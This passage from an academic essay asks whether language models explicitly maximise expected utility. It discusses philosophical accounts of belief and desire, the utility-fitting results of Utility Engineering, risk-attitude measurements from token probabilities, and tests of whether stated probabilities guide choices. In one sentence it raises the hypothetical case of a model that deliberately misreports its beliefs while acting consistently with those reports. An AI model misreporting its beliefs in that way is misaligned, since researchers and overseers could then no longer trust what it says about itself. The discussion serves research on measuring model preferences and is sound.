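Another version, psychofunctionalism, takes its description of what beliefs and desires do from scientific psychology. A language agent works very differently inside from a person, so a psychofunctionalist may deny that it has beliefs even if it satisfies every everyday truth about them. Much of the argument about functionalism concerns how detailed the description should be. Under a loose description, even a thermostat has beliefs and desires, because it registers a temperature and acts to bring it closer to a target. A strict one excludes Martians who talk and plan exactly as we do. Chalmers responds by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat can have a goal in this sense, and researchers can still ask which goals a system has and how they affect its behaviour.

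### Are utilities mental states?

Decision theorists have a parallel dispute over whether utilities are psychological states (the mentalistic reading) or summaries of choices (the behaviouristic reading). Philosophers usually prefer the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha favours the mentalistic reading for describing agents, but argues that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behaviouristic one.

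Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, agrees with the economists that preferences are patterns in choices, and argues that this view suits even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. A researcher could accept this view of a language model's preferences and still look inside the network for the probabilities and values that produce its choices.

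The theorems of Savage and others supply one description that fits an agent's preferences, but other descriptions fit them too, so the theorems may support the behaviouristic reading less than they seem to. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Lyle Zynda's work to examine when two such descriptions differ only in wording. It compares several theories that yield identical preferences and concludes that not all of them are psychologically equivalent.

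In one earlier example, an agent with "confidences" of 1.6 and 1.0 is plausibly the same as one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, just as a length is the same in feet and inches. In another, one agent gives rain a 50% chance and the other gives it an 80% chance. A change of units can't account for this difference, because only the second agent thinks rain is more likely than not. If this is a real difference between agents with the same preferences, it must lie in something besides their preferences.

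The claim that a model explicitly maximises expected utility requires the mentalistic reading of beliefs and desires. On the behaviouristic reading, a model maximises expected utility just by behaving as if it does, so "explicitly" has no mechanism to refer to.

### What makes information explicit

People also use the word "explicit" in several ways. Kirsh (2009) explains in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* that in cognitive psychology, knowledge is explicit if the person can put it into words. This definition depends too much on speech to be useful here, because a model might use the 80% without being able to report it, or report it and then not use it.

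Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, emphasised how quickly a system can access information, and questioned the common idea that information is explicit when it has a definite form and location. Roughly, the time needed to access explicit information should not grow with the size of the representation. Suppose a prompt lists the results of 1,000 earlier plays of gamble A, of which 800 were wins. The list implies an 80% win rate, but the network has to count the wins to find it, and a longer list takes longer to count. If the network has already stored 0.8, it can immediately multiply that number by the value of the prize.

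This matters for probes because a sufficiently powerful probe can do the counting itself and recover a probability that the network never calculated. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement and treats explicitness as a matter of degree. A similar compromise seems right for expected utility. The probability should have an identifiable state of its own, and later parts of the network should be able to use it with little further computation.

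### Standards proposed for language models

Recent work on language models has mostly focused on internal states. Chalmers calls for "propositional interpretability", which means working out a system's attitudes towards whole propositions. Finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a network doesn't tell us whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we may not know whether the network treats it as a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

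Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records attitudes such as beliefs and desires as they occur. His short example, for a chess program, contains a goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. This is close to what a test for expected utility needs, but the log would also have to include the alternative moves and how much the program values each result. Chalmers finds that existing methods are far from producing such a log. Probes usually need examples with known answers. Researchers know whether a statement about Paris is true, but they rarely have independent information about a model's goals.

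Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* why they look inside models even though many theories of belief don't require it. An experimenter can pay people for honest forecasts. In one scheme, a person announces a probability *x* for an event and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects to earn more by saying so, with an expected payment of 84 cents for announcing 0.8 and 80 cents for announcing certainty. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it, but a researcher can read its activations.

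Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a representation to count as a belief. A model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of this table shows each requirement adapted to the chance of winning a gamble.

| Requirement | What it means for beliefs in general | What it would mean for the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It reads about 0.8 when the odds are 80% |
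| Coherence | It respects logic and probability, and survives rephrasing | The chances of winning and losing add up to 1, however the question describes them |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | One probe works for gambles, weather and medical cases |
| Use | The model relies on it, as a belief, to decide what to output | Lowering it makes the gamble less attractive |

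Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a probe has found a model's beliefs. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on one set of common facts, but when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

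Coherence alone is also too weak, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" would be about as coherent as one of "this is true". Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in every subject might still have beliefs of a kind, but nobody could use a probe from one subject to discover its beliefs about another. To illustrate the use requirement, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. When asked what to take out in the rain, the model should then stop recommending an umbrella and perhaps suggest a newspaper. The later sections on stated probabilities and interventions cover actual tests of use.

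Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that these requirements don't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a sufficient basis for action without necessarily believing it. An engineer who thinks a beam will probably hold may accept that it won't if people are going to walk underneath. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief should vary only with the evidence. Current probes are too coarse to detect this difference. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with how models behave across many contexts.

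Their objection is especially strong for expected utility, which needs a probability that stays the same when only the value of the prize changes. If a model's internal "chance of winning" falls from 80% to 60% just because the prize becomes a life-saving drug, that internal state is mixing probability with value. A researcher can check for this by varying the prize and reading the probe each time, so I think the objection applies more to the data researchers have used than to probing itself. Behaviour alone also cannot rule out the rival mechanisms described in the previous section.

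Desires have no standard as well developed as the one for beliefs. A model's belief about whether Paris is the capital of France can be checked against the facts, but no fact outside the model determines whether its utility for a prize is accurate. One substitute is to measure the model's utilities from its choices in some lotteries, then check whether a probe's readings predict its choices in others.

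A utility might also fall short of a desire. Friedman and Duede discuss a list of eight features that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use in arguing that language models have desires. On this list, a system that desires something typically acts to bring it about, takes pleasure when it seems to happen, believes that it is good, and attends to information that bears on it, among other things. A system doesn't need all eight features to qualify, only enough of them. A number that did nothing except multiply a probability would be a utility in the formula, but it would give the system few of these features.

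### Two imagined models

The choice of standard matters most when a model's behaviour and its internal structure support different answers. A hypothetical "seamless" model makes choices that fit expected utility perfectly, even for unfamiliar prizes and odds. Researchers fully understand its network and know that it turns the description of each option directly into a single score. Apart from the words of the prompt, nothing in the network corresponds to the chance or the prize separately.

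Suppose an "erratic" model is offered the earlier choice between options A and B. It forms a separate state for each chance and each prize, and correctly multiplies each chance by its prize. But four times out of ten, a habit of choosing the option with the shorter description overrides the result.

| Account | Seamless model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism | Has beliefs and desires | Has them if attributing them still helps to predict its choices |
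| Dispositionalism | Has them if it also reasons as a believer would | In between |
| Representationalism | Lacks them, at least about these gambles | Probably has them, since its states have content and usually affect the choice |
| Functional role | Probably lacks them, since no state does either job | Has them to the extent that its states do the two jobs |

Some of these verdicts depend on details. Lewis's interpreter, who can see the network, might hesitate to attribute beliefs and desires to the seamless model, though Dennett's would not. A psychofunctionalist might deny beliefs to both models because neither works as a human mind does. The erratic model may fail Fodor's third condition if its habit takes over so often that everyday psychology is no longer largely true of it.

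Real language models raise a milder version of the same conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that these models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have stable tendencies to act. Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which is a serious problem if having a desire means pursuing something by whatever route is available. One could reply that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own aims, or that a single underlying aim, such as pleasing the user, produces all the variation. AI agents that write software strengthen the case for desires because they plan, run tests and change course when a plan fails, but the user usually sets their goals.

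Whether the two imagined models explicitly maximise expected utility is easier to settle. The seamless model doesn't, because it has no separate states to combine, although it is an excellent as-if maximiser. The erratic model computes expected utility but doesn't reliably maximise it, because it often doesn't choose the option with the highest result. An interpretivist can accept both conclusions and still insist that the seamless model has beliefs and the erratic one barely does.

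The sensible standard for the claim about mechanism considers both what a state represents and how the network uses it. A state counts as an outcome's probability if it carries information about how likely the outcome is and the network uses it as a probability. A state counts as a utility if it measures how much the model values the outcome and the network uses it as a utility. A researcher who also wants to say that the model has beliefs and desires should name the account of belief and desire that supports that conclusion.

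### Computation, belief and consciousness

Whether a model computes expected utility, whether it has beliefs and desires, and whether it is conscious are separate questions. C51, the game-playing program from the previous section, chooses actions by calculating expected returns, but few people would say on that basis alone that it believes or wants anything. People have beliefs and desires, but how often they calculate expected utilities is still an open question.

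The claim about expected utility concerns only computation and belief. The formula requires probabilities and utilities, and neither has to be consciously experienced. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticises arguments that language models have no minds, recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to them than about attributing beliefs and desires. Chalmers likewise thinks a log of a system's conscious states would be much harder to build than a log of its goals and judgements, because logging conscious states would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to experience.

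## Testing whether choices fit a utility function

Fit is the easiest of the five levels of evidence to test because it requires only the model's answers. A researcher collects many choices, finds the utilities that best reproduce them, and checks whether the same utilities predict other choices. If they don't, that is evidence against the claim, at least for those outcomes. If they do, the mechanism is still unknown, but the researcher has estimated utilities to look for inside the network.

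### Measuring utilities from paired choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for language models that later studies have reused. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt shows a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asks it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked each question ten times in each order, which gave them 20 answers per pair.

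Models don't always give the same answer, so the method treats an outcome's utility as varying from one answer to the next. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at that moment. To find how often it picks *x* over *y*, we divide the difference between their averages by the combined spread of their utilities:

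$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of picking *x* is then Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0.8, a mug has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference in averages is 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6, so the AI model should pick the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

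A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted percentages are close to the observed ones. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues used a sample. After each round of questions, they favoured pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. In the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, 8,965 pairs were enough to fit the 1,000 averages and variances. They then tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs that they had held back, which matters because 1,000 adjustable numbers can fit a lot of noise.

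Next, suppose a lottery offers a 25% chance of a horse, with a utility of 1.6, and a 75% chance of the mug, with a utility of 0.2. The lottery's expected utility is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the model should prefer the kayak, which has a utility of 0.8. A model that ignored the odds and averaged the two utilities would value the lottery at 0.9 and choose it instead.

Lotteries also test the distances between utilities, which the Thurstonian model infers only from how often the answers vary. The distances pass this test if they predict choices between lotteries, which a ranking alone could not do.

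### Completeness, transitivity and independence

Completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, means that the agent can compare any two options. A forced choice always produces an answer, so researchers repeat the question and measure the share of answers that go to the option chosen more often. A model that prefers one option should pick it nearly every time, whichever is listed first. Random choices would average about 59% over 20 trials, because they would seldom split exactly ten and ten.

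Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of strict preference, and two of them are circular, so random preferences would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of independence, the axiom about components that two lotteries share. Suppose each lottery's outcome depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn, and a person chooses between lotteries A and B, then separately between C and D.

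| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain, but D over C, because both are long shots and D pays more. The two choices differ only in the last column, where the options in each pair pay the same amount. If we leave out that shared part, an expected utility maximiser prefers A to B exactly when

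$$0.11\,U(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,U(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,U(\$0)$$

and prefers C to D under exactly the same condition. If $5 million has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the condition is that $1 million has a utility above 10/11, or about 0.91. No utility for $1 million can therefore produce both A and D.

The test needs some adjustment for a model whose answers vary. Under the Thurstonian formula, the model should pick the more valuable option more than half the time, whatever the variances. A model that usually picks A should therefore usually pick C, though perhaps at a different rate. Picking A 80% of the time and D 80% of the time would be a clear violation.

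Allais's example also appears in many textbooks, so a researcher should change the prizes and odds to rule out a memorised answer. Failing the test would be evidence against expected utility maximisation but not against every kind of explicit calculation, since a model might combine values with probabilities but give extra weight to certain outcomes.

### The results of *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones of 2024. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Larger and more capable models generally answered more decisively, had fewer cycles in their preferences and made choices that fitted a utility function better.

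For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o appears to be higher, about 2.5% if the logarithm Mazeika and colleagues report is base 10. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, while utilities fitted to random answers predicted 50.3%. When GPT-4o was asked the same question repeatedly, its answers agreed with each other 90.3% of the time.

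These results are good evidence that the larger models rank outcomes consistently across thousands of separate questions. But fitting a utility function to choices between single outcomes can't show whether the models weigh value by probability, or what produces the ranking. The models' utilities grew more alike as the models grew more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A model could have learned from human writing that people prefer a cure for a disease to a mug, and any of the rival mechanisms described earlier could then reproduce that ranking.

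The lottery results test expected utility more directly. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare lotteries with other options, fitted a utility to each lottery from those choices, and measured how far it was from the expected utility of the prizes. More capable models had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.87 between capability and error. The plotted errors range from roughly 1.0 down to 0.3, while the utilities span about −3 to 3. The best models therefore came closer to expected utility but still missed it by a noticeable amount.

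One of their example lotteries is an even chance of $100 or nothing. With even odds, weighting outcomes by probability gives the same result as plain averaging, so lotteries with uneven odds, like the horse and the mug, are the most informative. A useful benchmark would be the error of a rule that ignores the odds.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries without stated odds. They compared a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average of its utilities for individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The gap was again smaller in more capable models, though the correlation (−0.68) was weaker than for lotteries with stated odds. They conclude that models do more than plug stated odds into a formula. The result is encouraging, but even if a model had learned its general attitude towards Democrats separately, that attitude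 would also tend to lie near the average of its attitudes towards particular Democrats.

Another experiment tested whether models value things as means to an end. In one of its 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. In more capable models, the utilities of working hard and not working hard were closer to those implied by these odds and the utilities of the two possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the fit was much worse. They take this as evidence that models value some things for their likely results. But a stored favourable score for hard work, learned from text in which hard work usually pays off, would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could tell a model that Bob's employer punishes hard work and see whether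 the utility of working hard falls by the right amount.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a given museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is far better than chance with many paintings to choose from, so the utilities predict more than replies of "A" or "B". But the models named a different option almost 40% of the time, and these questions involve no odds, so they don't test whether a model weighs utilities by probability. A strong association between a museum and its most famous painting could also produce the same answer to both the open and the A-or-B questions.

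Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the answers that a simulated assembly of US citizens had given. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its open-ended answers matched its highest utility 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% after it. They say that the model mostly kept its use of underlying utilities, but the link between its utilities and its answers was already weak before the training.

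The study's most striking claim concerns exchange rates between lives. From choices about different numbers of people, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve to each country of the form

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

and found the numbers of lives at which two curves reach the same utility. If two countries share the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1, and a difference of only 0.35 gives 2 to 1. Modest differences in utility can therefore become dramatic ratios, which makes it important to know how much of a difference comes from the way the questions are put.

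### Objections to the method

Some models pick the same letter even when the options are swapped. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When they raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Counting a consistent "A" as a tie also improved predictions of held-out choices across many models.

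This is a good reply to the charge that the preferences are meaningless, but it is less reassuring about the distances between utilities. If a strong habit of answering "A" overrides a weak preference, the averaged answers hide the small difference and show a tie. Two pairs of outcomes could then look equally close when one pair is further apart, which would lead to errors in predictions about lotteries.

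A forced choice may also create the appearance of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues can point to their random baseline in reply, since utilities fitted to forced answers from a model with no preferences would not predict held-out choices. But the format does hide some reluctance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured how much probability models give to the permitted letters before software picks a token. Most models gave the letters nearly all the probability, but Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter to other tokens, which a researcher who looked only at its "A" and "B" answers would miss.

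Wording is a more serious concern. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced the letters with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages of software engineering work. The utilities stayed strongly correlated. However, they ran these checks on only two closely related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the correlation across many outcomes can be strong even if the utilities of a few change a lot.

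Changes of context can have much larger effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure as when it contained one about practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%. A treat may be a different outcome from a routine purchase, so choosing differently need not be inconsistent. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate by 36%, which is harder to explain this way.

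*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from models' choices how much they would pay for things. It also cites studies in which assigning a persona substantially changed a model's expressed preferences. Researchers therefore have to demonstrate fixed utilities for each model across the contexts of interest, and testing only rephrased questions is too narrow.

The choices are also hypothetical, so the model doesn't receive the kayak and no painting is burned. The open questions in *Utility Engineering* come closest to addressing this problem, but they are hypothetical too. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that models may assume different starting points. A model that believes researchers have already cured cancer might put a low value on reading that "cancer has been cured". A utility fitted to hypothetical answers therefore partly reflects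 the model's beliefs, which a test of expected utility needs to separate from its values.

### Risk attitudes from token probabilities

With an open model, researchers can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of asking the same question many times. Buchanan and Foster show that the standard rule for turning a language model's logits into token probabilities is mathematically identical to a random-utility model used in economics. One can describe the language model as adding random noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The difference between the logits of "A" and "B" then measures how strongly the language model prefers one option to the other.

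They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. This is the expected utility of an agent whose utility for a return *w* is *w* − β*w*², because the average of *w*² is σ² + μ². Every model had a positive β, so every model was averse to risk. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

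Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 10% and 30%. At the lower value of β, A is worth 5 − 0.0031 × 125 = 4.6 and B is worth 10 − 0.0031 × 1,000 = 6.9. At the higher value, A is worth 3.6 and B is worth −1.4. The formula therefore predicts that Qwen will usually choose B and Ministral will usually choose A.

Buchanan and Foster also tested the models against several axioms, after correcting for position where the test allowed it. They scored each from 0 to 1.

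| Test | What a good score requires | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Not forming cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treating two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same relative odds when a clearly worse third option appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

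The low reflexivity scores mean that most models strongly favoured one position when the two portfolios were identical. This supports the idea that letter habits determine the answer when a model has no preference. The last test adds a third option to the menu, whereas the independence axiom that Allais's choices challenge is about changing a component that two lotteries share. The extra option usually changed the strength of the models' preferences but not their ranking. These failures still matter here because expected utility depends on the strength of preferences.

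The good fit of a formula derived from expected utility is weaker evidence of explicit maximisation than it looks. The prompts gave each portfolio's average return and spread but did not list individual outcomes with their probabilities. A model could fit the formula by trading off average return against spread, without weighting any outcome by its probability.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to show two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices came close to both targets. Such training could help with later tests, because a researcher would know which value of β to expect before looking inside the network.

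### When preferences don't affect behaviour

If a model's utilities guide its actions, they should affect what it does as well as which letter it picks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests this. Their fitted utilities, described earlier, predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English.

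Each prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language model judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 of these comparisons and excluded ties from the win rates.

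They ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt. Without these comparisons, a null result might only have meant that the judges couldn't detect better work or that the models couldn't produce it.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| A direct plea for strong work instead of none | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
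| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| A harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The win rate is for the first prompt named in each row. Zhou and Ackerman also examined each of the 28 combinations of model and task separately. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of them, while the direct plea reliably improved it in 25.

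Several other explanations fail. The effect did not grow with the difference in utility between the two outcomes. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help, and they did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with no stated consequence. The models were capable of better work, since the direct plea improved their results on the same tasks.

How much this counts against explicit maximisation depends on what the models believed. For an expected utility maximiser, the benefit of extra effort is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by how much better the promised outcome is than no funding. If extra effort raises that chance from 20% to 30%, the benefit is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for an outcome 10 units better than no funding, and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for an outcome 2 units better. But if the model thinks the sponsor is fictional, or that effort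 won't change the result, both benefits are zero and the model has no reason to write better for the outcome it prefers.

The results for harmful causes make it less plausible that the models completely disbelieved the promise, because a model that ignored it would have no reason to write worse when the cause was harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a learned reluctance to help with harmful requests could explain the drop without any weighing of consequences. A better experiment would ask each model how likely the sponsor was to pay and how much effort would help, then check whether the utilities mattered more when those estimates were higher.

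Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes do not show that those outcomes motivate a model. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for the tasks and models they tested, which did not include the most capable models available. The utilities may still predict some behaviour outside the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

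This partial transfer makes sense if the fitted utilities mostly describe how a model evaluates things when a question calls for it. Advising someone where to donate is close to choosing between two outcomes, but writing a better incident report to please a sponsor is not. An explicit maximiser could behave this way if it used its utilities only for some kinds of decision, but so could a model with a separate habit for each kind.

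Games provide a test between these extremes because their rules spell out the consequences of a choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions, then used them to predict the final round of several games. It used the final round because no moves follow it, so differences in planning cannot explain a failed prediction. Predicted and observed results still differed, most consistently in how much money the model itself won.

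### What the fitted utilities have to predict

Before examining the network's internals, a researcher needs utilities that stay stable and predict choices in settings not used to fit them. The safest procedure is to fit the utilities once, publish them and not change them afterwards, because refitting them for each new kind of question would let almost any behaviour pass the test.

The new settings should include lotteries with uneven odds and more than one prize, Allais-style pairs with unfamiliar outcomes, and decisions the model makes during a task. For each one, the researcher should write down what the rival mechanisms predict. A success rate of 90% is weak evidence if a rule that ignores the odds would reach 88%, but stronger evidence if that rule would reach only 60%.

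Later tests depend on the result. Training a probe for value requires target numbers, and testing an intervention requires a prediction of how large a change should reverse a choice. If the horse is worth 1.6 in questions about preferences and 0.5 when the model is booking a holiday, a researcher cannot know which number to look for in the network, and a failed search would tell us very little.

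## Testing whether stated probabilities guide choices

The easiest way to get an outcome probability from a model is to ask for one, but the stated probability may be unrelated to how the model chooses.

Suppose a contract pays 10 if a task succeeds and costs 5 if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, accepting is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above one in three. More generally, an action that gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails is worth taking when

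$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

A model that gives the task a 20% chance of success and accepts, or a 60% chance and declines, may seem to ignore its own estimate only because the amounts in the contract don't match its utilities. For an agent that minds losses three times as much as it values gains, a loss of 5 counts as 15 against a gain of 10, so the threshold for accepting is 15/25, or 60%. If this agent states 50% and declines, it is using its estimate correctly.

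A language model writes its estimate and its decision as separate pieces of text, which need not draw on the same information. It might estimate the chance of success by giving a figure that people often give in similar cases, then decide whether to accept a contract by repeating common advice about contracts. Training could also distort the probabilities a model states without changing its decisions. Even plain facts can fail to affect a choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model moving around a grid correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but went that way anyway.

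Asking for a probability and a choice in one conversation creates a different problem, because the model can make its second answer match its first. Researchers therefore often use separate contexts that share only the description of the case. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a probability prompt that contains the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs, and averages five answers. In this design, a stated "60%" cannot cause the choice, because it isn't in the context when the model chooses. Researchers can show at most that the same internal estimate underlies both answers.

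### Two conditions that assume no utility function

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model's stated probabilities guide its choices without knowing what the model values. They present it as a practical version of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it. They give the model evidence about each patient and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate context, they give it the same evidence and ask what it would do. They also know whether the patient has the condition, but they never tell the model.

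The first condition, sufficiency, is that the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects its choice. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy. If it acted only on the 30%, it would be picking the 40 by chance, so illness should be about equally common in the two groups. If 20 of the 40 are really ill but only 10 of the 60 are, the model used information that its stated probability left out.

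Sufficiency doesn't require accurate beliefs. If half of each group were ill, the model's stated 30% would be wrong, but the model could still be acting on it. A model that states random numbers and acts at random also satisfies sufficiency, so Yamin and colleagues add a second condition, monotonicity. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill.

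With only two actions, this means the model diagnoses illness more often as its stated risk rises. The tests also let the model defer, which might become more common at first and then less common as the risk rises. We can handle this by giving each action a number *d* for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose *d* is 0 for ruling out illness, 0.4 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing illness.

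| Stated risk | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.88 |

The average rises at each step, so these choices satisfy monotonicity even though deferral rises and then falls. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups and use a program to find the values of *d* that make the smallest increase in the average between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If no values can prevent a decrease, the model's choices violate monotonicity.

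Sufficiency doesn't depend on the utilities either. Whatever an agent values, two patients with the same probability of illness give each action the same expected utility, so the agent should treat them alike. Yamin and colleagues allow for random variation by considering any agent that chooses its action probabilities *q* to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) - C(q)$$

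where *x* is the evidence, *θ* is whether the patient is ill, and *C* is a penalty for departing from some baseline mix of actions. One choice of *C* gives the standard rule that converts a language model's logits into token probabilities.

The tests allow utility to depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, a utility function that assigned 1 to whatever the model did would fit any behaviour. The restriction also means that a model can fail for more than one reason. Suppose a model acts on exactly the probability it states but is more reluctant to diagnose young people at the same stated risk. If its stated probabilities don't fully account for age, its choices will carry extra information about who is ill, and it will fail sufficiency.

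Yamin and colleagues prove that a model satisfies both conditions exactly when its stated beliefs and actions match those of some near-rational agent that really holds those beliefs. This observational equivalence falls well short of showing that the model has such beliefs. A lookup table with suitable entries would satisfy both conditions, as would a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs and acted consistently with the misreports. Sufficiency also holds for agents that distort probabilities before weighing them, such as people who overweight small chances, so it isn't specific to expected utility.

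### Results on medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, which covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They sampled 200 cases per task and repeated each question five times.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained a program to predict from the stated probability alone whether each patient was ill, then added the model's action as an input. For the three stronger model settings, adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions by only about 5% or 6% on average. The failure was larger for Llama, and larger for heart disease than for the other tasks.

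| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the action | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
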